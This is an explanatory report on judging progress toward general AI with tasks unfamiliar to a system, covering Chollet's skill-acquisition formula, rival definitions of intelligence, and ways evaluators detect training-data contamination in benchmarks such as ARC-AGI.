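# Measuring progress toward general intelligence with tasks unfamiliar to the system

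## Why test a system on tasks it has not seen before?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the generality of a human mind. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a 1997 definition describing machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

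One way to judge how close a system has come to AGI is to give it new tasks and see how well it does and how much practice it needs. Much of the case for this method comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the habit of rating AI systems by their results at particular tasks, especially games.

### What the chess and Go programs could not do

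In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a strong chess program would need all of them. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had none of these abilities in anything like their human form. It won with two parts, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes as a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores each resulting position. According to Chollet, neither the program nor the know-how behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

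Go was much harder for computers. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that played only Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. It beat the champion Ke Jie the following year. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

Its successor, AlphaZero, used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It started from the rules and random moves, played against itself, and reached a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests descended from Chollet's paper, overlooked this result when it wrote that researchers had to "rebuild entirely new systems per game". The DeepMind team did have to train a separate copy for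 each game, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The learning method therefore had some generality, across board games with fixed rules, but each trained copy could play only the game it had learned.

Skill can be narrow even within a single game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and these programs won more than 97% of their games against it. The attackers did not play Go well but won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the trick and repeat it without a computer's help. KataGo's developer later added positions of this kind to its training, but this helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retuned attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very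 extensively before each move.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

People learn to play chess well using abilities that would also help them with many other things, so it is reasonable to take a grandmaster to be intelligent. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because a machine can reach the same level of skill in a different way. Skill here means how well a system does one particular task. An ability, as psychologists use the word, is broader and underlies skill at many tasks, including some that the person has never tried.

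This argument invites the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. Chollet answers that the complaint confuses a process with its product. The people who worked out how to build a chess program used intelligence that they could have applied to other problems. The program is the product of that intelligence, and he considers it no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

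Developers can raise a program's skill at a task in two ways. They can write their own knowledge into it, as the builders of Deep Blue did, or they can supply more training data. To show how far data alone can go, François Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move, and treats any new situation as the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well, but it would still be useless outside that game. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, comes close to this. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. These limits may not matter to someone who only wants a machine that plays Dota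 2, but they do matter when people treat its score as a sign of broader ability.

Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, and crystallised intelligence, which is stored knowledge and practised skill. Working out the rule behind an unfamiliar pattern uses fluid intelligence, while recalling the capital of Peru uses crystallised intelligence. Both are part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as the dominant empirical framework for human abilities. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. Intelligence tests for people also rely on the assumption that nobody has practised the questions.

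### Language models and their training data

That assumption easily fails for machines, especially language models. A language model is a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of adjustable values, not hand-written rules) that learns to predict the next word in a passage of text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers this task unlike chess, because predicting well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and so makes many other tasks possible. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that acts over many steps in an environment, for example by running code or playing a game, and chooses each action after receiving the result of the last. The harness is the software around the model that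 feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

Developers train a model on one set of data and test it on another, which they hold back so that the score reflects more than memory. This separation is hard to maintain for language models because their training text includes much of the internet and may contain the test questions or close copies of them. Such overlap is called contamination, and a contaminated score does not distinguish problems the model solved from ones it remembered.

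In a small example from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation's staff gave Google's Gemini 3 a series of grid puzzles in which digits stand for colours. The prompt did not name the test or explain the colour code, but in its written reasoning the model matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the test does. Gemini 3 had very probably met much of the test's material in training. This does not prove that it had seen these particular puzzles, but the format was no longer new to it.

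### A ladder of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system has already met. Chollet distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that hold no uncertainty for the system or its developer | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible continuation |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after training on many similar ones | An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in pictures it has not seen |
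| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations that its developers could not foresee | A robot that can enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

A conventional test of machine learning measures only local generalization, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning, the family of methods behind modern neural networks, at this local level, and thought that arguably no AI system had yet achieved broad generalization.

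It is less clear where the language models of 2026 belong on the ladder. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, since language models did things that nobody had directly trained them to do. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, but ties their success to fields that their training covers well and in which software can check an answer exactly. Both descriptions could fit the same model, because the ladder does not specify how far one task lies from another. Chollet tries to measure that distance with a formula for intelligence.

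People are on the top rung because the scope, meaning the set of tasks over which intelligence is measured, includes what people do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general. They point out that Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player in history, but he is not good at chess compared with a computer. Chollet had already conceded much of this, noting that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. The disagreement is largely about the word "general". Like Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, but they would extend the scope to important tasks that no human can do.

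### New to the system, new to its developers

A task may be new to a system but familiar to its developers. Chollet therefore separates system-centric generalisation, the ability to handle situations that the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. His example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests. Its developer, Evans, could study that kind of puzzle, work out a method and code it. A given puzzle might be new to the program, but the program solved it with the method Evans had already worked out.

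A harness can play the same role today. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a trial with Duke University in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness. It scored 97.1% in a game environment that the harness's builders knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Two environments are a small sample, but the gap is close to the maximum possible, and the most likely explanation is that much of the higher score reflected the builders' work.

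Adding more tasks to a test does not remove the problem, because developers who can see fifty tasks in advance can prepare a system for all fifty. A task is unfamiliar in the strict sense if neither training nor task-specific design has given the system the solution or a similar one. Language models add a complication that Evans did not face. Their training text may contain a puzzle that their developers have never seen, so a task that is new to the developers may still be familiar to the system.

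### Three families of definition

How much unfamiliar tasks matter depends on the definition of AGI. Definitions fall roughly into three groups, which Goldfeder and colleagues also use. Economic definitions include the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Breadth-based definitions compare a system with people across many mental abilities, as in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) and a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Under adaptive definitions, such as the one in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, AGI is a system that learns new things as efficiently as people do.

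Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition of AGI. The claim held only when the standard was task performance. It failed when the standard was skill acquisition, and the economic definition gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, and the sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date.

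In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

ARC Prize calls the economic definition a useful goal but a wrong measure of intelligence. It argues that enough data or built-in knowledge can produce skill at work, just as it did at chess. This is contestable, since an employer may not care how a machine became competent. From here on, this report focuses on the adaptive definition, and it will return to the economic and breadth-based definitions as alternatives.

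## How is intelligence defined as the ability to learn new skills?

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill it gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. His formula for this expresses knowledge, practice and novelty in a common unit taken from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures information by the length of computer programs.

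### Information as program length

The algorithmic complexity of a string, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Chollet writes it as H(s). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it by looping a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because any program that prints it must contain more or less the whole string. Programs are also strings of symbols, so they have a complexity too.

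He also uses relative complexity, H(a|b), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a when given b as input. If program b sorts a list from smallest to largest and program a sorts it from largest to smallest, H(a|b) is small because a short instruction turns b into a. If b is unrelated to a, H(a|b) is about as large as H(a). The difference between H(a) and H(a|b) is the amount of information b contains about a.

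These lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, which can be included in the program. That addition hardly matters for long programs but can matter for very short ones.

### The terms of the formula

Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. The "intelligent system" trains on a task and generates a "skill program", which then performs the task on its own. When a neural network learns a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. During training, the system receives situations, responds to them and gets feedback, a sequence Chollet calls a curriculum. The skill program is then tested on new situations, and its average score is its skill. A skill program solves the task if its skill reaches a threshold, θ.

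Every solvable task has a shortest program, Sol, that reaches the threshold. The three main terms are measured relative to the length of Sol.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is how far the situations in the test differ from those the system could learn from. Chollet takes the shortest program that does as well as possible in training (TrainSol), adds the system in its initial state (IS₀), and measures how much of the solution is still missing:

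$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol,\, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

He describes this as the fraction of the solution that the training program "explains", but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. A value of 0 means that nothing remains to be worked out, while a value near 1 means that the training program and the initial system are almost no help. Including the initial system makes the measure developer-aware, because anything useful that the developers built in lowers the difficulty.

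He illustrates the idea with points on a line, each labelled true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels the test point −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because it keeps information that the short rule discards.

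Priors (P) are what the system already knows about the task before it meets it:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

P is 1 if the developers wrote the whole solution into the system and 0 if nothing in the system bears on the task.

Experience (E) is the task-relevant information that the system receives while it learns. At each step t, Chollet asks how much the new data could reduce what is missing from the solution, given the system's state at that moment, and he adds up the steps:

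$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t,\, data_t) \right]$$

Irrelevant data doesn't add to a system's experience (E), and neither does repeating something it has already absorbed. Suppose a fast learner masters a task in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred steps of the same curriculum. E stops growing after ten steps for the fast learner but grows through all hundred for the slow learner, because the information is still new to it. E can therefore exceed 1, unlike generalization difficulty (GD) and priors (P).

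The complete formula combines these terms over a set of tasks, the scope. With T for a task and C for a curriculum, the intelligence I of a system is

$$I = \mathrm{Avg}_{T}\left( \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right)$$

The fraction divides generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience. P_C is the probability of a curriculum, and the sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets less credit. The weight ω_T is the value the evaluator places on solving the task, and it is multiplied by the threshold θ_T. The formula then averages the results over all tasks in the scope. Chollet also gives a second version that replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

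### Two invented learners

The numbers in this example are invented. Two systems reach the same skill on one task, each by a single curriculum that always succeeds.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 | 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 |

The two systems would score the same on a test of skill. The formula gives System A three times System B's score because System A needed a third as much information. If System A reached the threshold in only half of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.83, which is still higher than System B's.

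The formula also discounts skill that developers "buy", as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge or adding training data. If a developer codes the solution by hand, priors rise to 1 and the system has nothing left to work out, so generalisation difficulty and the score both fall to 0. Once the training situations cover nearly everything the test could contain, the simplest program that fits them will also pass the test, so generalisation difficulty again falls towards 0.

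### Human tasks and innate knowledge

The formula can't be calculated until someone chooses the tasks and their values. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, and he defends the choice by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, so fitness is general in a sense, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited way.

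He also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that any two methods for finding the best solution to a problem perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner can therefore beat chance only by making assumptions that suit the problems it faces.

People are born with some assumptions of this kind. Chollet argues that a fair test for people and machines should require only this innate knowledge, and so should avoid language, learned symbols such as arrows, and games that people may have practised. For a list he turns to the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which has four parts:

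- Objects and elementary physics: the world consists of objects that hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact.
- Agents and goals: some objects have intentions and act efficiently to achieve them.
- Numbers and elementary arithmetic: people can compare, add and subtract small quantities.
- Elementary geometry and topology: people have a sense of distance, direction, and inside and outside.

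Psychologists have not settled what people know at birth, as he acknowledges. His argument also doesn't fully match the formula. He wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for human learning strategies, because those strategies are the intelligence he wants to measure. However, the term P covers the whole initial system, including its learning method, and it rises whenever that method contains assumptions that help with the task. He concedes that the line between knowledge and learning strategy is subjective.

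### What a test can measure

Nobody can compute the formula, because all three of its main terms depend on the shortest program that produces a certain output. To prove that a program is the shortest, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether such a program will eventually stop (the halting problem). Researchers can find short programs, but they cannot in general know that no shorter one exists.

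Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition of intelligence. He advises evaluators to hold most of its terms constant by comparing systems on the same tasks, at the same level of skill and with similar prior knowledge. The most intelligent system is then the one that needs the least experience to reach that level.

| Term | What a test can control | What it uses as a proxy |
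|---|---|---|
| Scope and task value | Which tasks appear and how much each counts | Often equal weights, in place of a judgement about each task |
| Skill threshold | What counts as a correct answer | None needed |
| Experience | The number of examples and attempts during the test | That number, in place of the relevant information they contain |
| Priors | What knowledge the tasks require | A list of assumed knowledge, in place of what each system knows |
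| Generalisation difficulty | Whether developers can see the tasks in advance | Human success rates or the designers' judgement |
| Probability of each curriculum | The examples and their order | An average over repeated runs |

Generalisation difficulty, the term that separates intelligence from practised skill, has the weakest proxy. When Chollet published ARC, a set of grid puzzles based on his principles, he listed the lack of any measure of this difficulty among its weaknesses. He planned to estimate each puzzle's difficulty from human performance and compare the estimates with an approximation of his formula. He wrote that a lack of correlation would count to some degree against the formula.

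Even the number of examples is hard to control once a task is public. ARC provides about three worked examples per puzzle, and Chollet chose puzzles for which he thought it would be hard to generate more. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes software that generates new examples for all 400 puzzles in the public training set. The organisers of a programming contest used it to produce 100,000 examples. Each puzzle has its own code, written by someone who already understood the rule, so the software does not help with secret puzzles.

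Chollet also sketched a test that would come closer to the formula. The learner would request new examples until it could solve the task reliably, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. Later game-based tests count a system's moves for a similar reason.

### A universal scale

An older, rival definition does not use humans as a reference point. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the statement that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up each time. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will learn this from the results and change its guess.

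They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, not experience. V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest description in bits. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit shortest description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit shortest description.

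The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards this preference on average. Chollet gives credit only where the simplest program that fits the training is not enough to solve the task.

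Deep Blue scores very low under both definitions. On Legg and Hutter's scale, it excels in one complicated environment that has a tiny weight and does badly elsewhere, so even a crude agent that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. The definitions differ in how they treat the source of an agent's ability. Legg and Hutter subtract nothing for built-in knowledge. They do reward fast learning, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns, and the range of environments makes it difficult to prepare an agent for everything in advance. Preparing an agent for the simplest environments, which have the most weight, would still raise its score.

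Chollet rejects any attempt to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. He holds that intelligence exists only relative to a scope, and that the human scope is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present. Defenders of the universal scale have a good reply to part of this, which is that the No Free Lunch theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. Chollet himself says that an even spread over all problems does not describe our universe. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) also points out that Legg and Hutter's formula works with a smaller set of environments, so researchers could restrict it to human tasks.

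The choice of programming language is a more serious difficulty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent's score can be made to depend almost entirely on any single environment by choosing a suitable reference machine, the idealised computer on which program lengths are measured. Legg and Hutter accept that the ranking of agents can change with the machine and that nobody has found an elegant solution, although they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Choosing a machine therefore involves a judgement about which tasks matter, which Chollet makes openly through his task values. The language can also affect Chollet's own terms, because the solution to a small puzzle may be short enough for the choice to matter.

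Universal intelligence is also impossible to compute, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians, for example, have a good definition of randomness and test for it as best they can, even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

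They also wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. If people didn't, that would be an interesting discovery about intelligence in the abstract. But a scale on which people might do poorly is a poor measure of how close a machine has come to the generality of a human mind. Chollet's human scope is better for that purpose.

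### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Pei Wang regards a system as intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its surroundings with too little knowledge and too few resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that the system must be finite, with too little storage and processing time for everything it might do. It must also work in real time and be open, meaning that nobody specifies the content of its tasks before building it.

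The openness requirement is close to Chollet's requirement that developers not know the tasks. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* endorses Chollet's requirement but prefers Wang's account of adaptation, in which a system uses its past to predict the future and divides its limited resources among unlimited demands. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adaptation in this sense concerns effort more than outcome, so a system may make the best possible use of what it has and still fail.

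Legg and Hutter give an example in which the intelligent choice leads to failure. A man lays out twenty banknotes and asks a player "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for saying yes, except in the thirteenth round, when a player who says yes is shot. Yes is still the intelligent answer in that round, and only a player who had failed to spot the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter deal with such cases by averaging over many environments, because good reasoning leads to success in most of them. Chollet's formula also averages over tasks and gives credit only for success. Wang's definition doesn't need this averaging, but as it stands it gives no number for ranking two systems.

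The three definitions also treat computing power differently. Wang's definition of intelligence includes having to work with too little of it. Chollet's formula counts only information, though he lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions. A system that solved a puzzle by trying billions of candidate programs would therefore not score lower for the computation it used. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

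The rat example is a fair objection to defining intelligence by efficiency. It applies to any version of Chollet's formula that penalizes computation, but it is weaker against the formula as he wrote it. People do take it as a sign of intelligence when one student understands a subject after one lesson and another needs ten. Legg and Hutter partly agree, since they list testing how quickly an agent learns from data as an advantage of their own measure.

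### Tests built on complexity alone

Researchers have tried to build usable tests from algorithmic information rather than from human tasks. José Hernández-Orallo developed one, the C-Test, around 2000. Its questions are letter sequences whose difficulty is measured by a form of complexity that can be computed because it also counts running time. For example, the sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave sensible results with people, but object that the test taker only observes and never acts. Chollet objects that one program generates the questions, so a developer who worked out that program could answer them all.

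A recent test of this family is SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, describe as "human-agnostic". They gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. A correct answer could simply print the sequence, list the positions of the ones, or express a real pattern. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

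where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers that gave a pattern, a list of positions and a printed copy. Each δ is a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the degree of compression. To estimate complexity, the team runs a huge number of small programs and records what they produce. Longer sequences are split into blocks and the estimates combined.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042. All its answers were correct, but every one was a list of positions. The newer models GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 because none of their formulas worked. The team's own method scored highest, at 1.000.

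Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that some models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on human-centred tests. The evidence for this is weak. Some older models printed every sequence unchanged and scored about 0.008, higher than the newer ones. A model that looks for a pattern and gets it slightly wrong scores lower than one that just prints the sequence, so the ranking may reflect how the models answered as much as what they could do. The perfect score is also weak evidence of ability, because the method that received it also supplies the measure of complexity. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that this method excels "by design".

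Familiarity also affected SuperARC's results. When the team included integer sequences, the models' scores rose considerably, probably because the models recognised well-known sequences from their training, so the team restricted the main ranking to binary sequences. SuperARC also measures how well a system compresses the data it is given without accounting for how much the system had to learn beforehand.

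### Should knowledge lower the score?

Under Chollet's formula, relevant knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways. It raises the priors in the denominator, and it limits the numerator, because generalisation difficulty can never exceed 1 minus the priors. This limit holds because adding the training program to the initial system cannot increase the share of the solution that is missing. For a system that needs no experience, the fraction could in theory reach 9 with priors of 0.1, but only 0.11 with priors of 0.9. Irrelevant knowledge, such as stored recipes when the task is a geometric puzzle, barely lowers the score.

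Deducting for experience is reasonable if the aim is to compare learners. A doctor who has seen a rare disease will recognise it sooner than a student, but that is little evidence of which of them learns faster. Legg and Hutter raise a similar question about children, who learn quickly but know little. They attribute the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately more to experience than to intelligence, although their formula does not deduct for experience.

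The opposing view is that well-organised knowledge is part of intelligence. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity, under limited resources, to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure". Under this definition, what a system has retained counts toward its intelligence if it helps the system to predict events, choose better actions or recover from disturbances. The best defence of Chollet's framework is that it does record such knowledge, but as skill. Measuring skill shows what a system can do, but a different measure is needed to show how well it will cope with the next unforeseen task.

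The reply works better for specific knowledge than for general ideas. Suppose a child learns the idea of symmetry from one puzzle and uses it to solve the next. Learning the idea took intelligence, but on the second puzzle the idea counts as a prior and lowers the score. Chollet avoids the problem by having the system start each task with only its built-in knowledge. He says the framework could be extended to learning over a lifetime, but does not write out the extension.

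For language models, it is hard to decide where learning begins. The relevant part of a model's training text counts as experience if learning begins before the model trains on it, and as priors if learning begins afterwards. Either way, it adds to the denominator, which combines priors and experience. Nobody can calculate how much it adds, because nobody knows how much of the text is relevant to a given puzzle. Chollet wrote in 2019 that evaluators should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Today's language models have more than the Core Knowledge that the test assumes, so their results are informative only where the additional knowledge gives them little help.

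## How can anyone tell that a task is unfamiliar to a system?

The most direct way to check whether a language model was trained on a task would be to search its training data. Outsiders can rarely do this, because the data are vast and developers disclose little about them. Developers can search for exact copies of a question, but similar questions are much harder to find. For example, two grid puzzles with the same rule but different colours may have almost no digits in common when the colours are written as numbers. Evaluators therefore choose questions that are unlikely to be in the training data, or look for signs in a model's answers that the questions were familiar.

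### Keeping the questions secret

The simplest precaution is to withhold the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the grid-puzzle test. The private set is used for the final scores in ARC Prize's competition, and in theory nothing has leaked from it. The semi-private set is at greater risk of leaking because ARC Prize has also used it to test commercial models. These run on their developers' computers, so every test sends the questions to a company that could store them.

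If test questions are kept secret and none leak, a system cannot have memorised the answers. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, which do occur.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models by a weighted average of several tests, also hides some test material to stop developers from gaming its index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave hidden material 40% of the weight in the version released on 4 September, twice the previous share. With version 5, released on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that private datasets made up most of the index for the first time. The weights listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* add up to a hidden share of 60%. That is a share of the weight rather than of the questions, since 91 office-work tasks count for as much as 3,000 questions about facts.

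Some of the tests in this 60% are more private than others. In September, Artificial Analysis listed only the solutions to CritPt, a set of physics problems, as held out, so a developer could read the problems and pay experts to solve them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists FrontierCode 2.0 as private, but its tasks are changes to real open-source projects, whose code is public. The 3,000 factual questions belong to AA-Omniscience, a test of what models know and how often they make things up. Hiding these questions makes cheating harder, but a model can still answer them only from facts it has already learned, so this part of the index measures crystallised intelligence.

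Version 5 also spread the models further apart. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the leading model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose trained values the developer releases for download) grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were not yet out. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind. IT之家 suggests that developers had inflated some scores by optimising for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but Artificial Analysis also replaced several tests and gave more weight to work by agents, so the totals can't be used to work out how much keeping questions secret mattered. A better way to measure that would be to give one model public and hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty, and compare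 its scores.

### Questions written after training

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. Evaluators can therefore use new exams and contests, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Anyone can inspect the questions, so this method does not require trust in the people who run the test.

Using a new exam is only a temporary safeguard, because any model whose training data runs past the exam date could have been trained on the questions and answers. Artificial Analysis replaced the 2024 AIME with the 2025 one in August 2025, then dropped that too in January 2026. A model's stated cutoff date may also be misleading, since developers can continue training it on newer material. A model with internet access can also look up the answers. Artificial Analysis prevents this in its office-work test by giving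 the model a computer with no internet connection.

A more basic weakness of relying on dates is that a question written yesterday may be a slight variation on one from an old contest. The system can't have seen the question itself, but it may have practiced on hundreds of similar ones.

### Altered versions of known tasks

Researchers can also change an old task so that a remembered answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) did this with eleven kinds of task. In one, models had to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 because a column carries at nine instead of ten. In another, the knights and bishops swapped places on the chessboard. GPT-4 and other models of the time had some success with the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. For similar reasons, other researchers have renamed the parts of planning puzzles and set coding tasks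 in little-used programming languages.

To test how much the method of solution matters, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and wrote two new versions of each for *MATH-Perturb*. The simple version kept the original method, while the hard version changed the problem enough that the method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored about 16 percentage points lower on the hard versions than on the originals. Models sometimes failed to detect the change and applied the original method anyway.

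A drop like this suggests that a model was relying on familiarity, but it could also occur because altered tasks are often harder. People make more mistakes in base 9 too, and a problem that can't be solved by the standard method may need a longer solution. Testing people on both versions would help to separate the two causes. If the score doesn't drop, the model did not depend on the exact form of the original, but it may still have been trained on many similar tasks.

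### Unsolved problems

Developers cannot train a model on a solution that nobody has found. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI used FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. It cannot have copied those solutions unless somebody had already published them without Epoch AI noticing.

However, familiar methods may be enough to solve a problem whose answer is unknown. The problem may have stayed open because few people tried it, or because nobody combined two known results. Both results may well have been in the training data of a model trained on the mathematical literature. ARC Prize (2025) similarly expects AI systems to make discoveries in scientific fields that their training covers well, and cites an early example from quantum physics. To judge how unfamiliar a solution was, mathematicians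 would have to compare its ideas with earlier work.

The 66 failures are hard to interpret too. Human mathematicians had not solved these problems either, so the failures provide little evidence about the gap between the model and people. ARC Prize, by contrast, keeps only tasks that ordinary people can do. For ARC-AGI-2, it gave each puzzle to two to ten people and kept only the puzzles that at least two non-experts solved. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor explanation for a model's failure on one of these puzzles.

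### New puzzles of a known kind

Keeping questions secret, using recent ones, altering known ones and posing open problems can all help to show that a particular question is new to a system. But a new question of a known kind demands much less than a new kind of task. Someone who has solved a thousand sudokus already knows how to approach tomorrow's, and solving it takes only local generalisation on Chollet's ladder.

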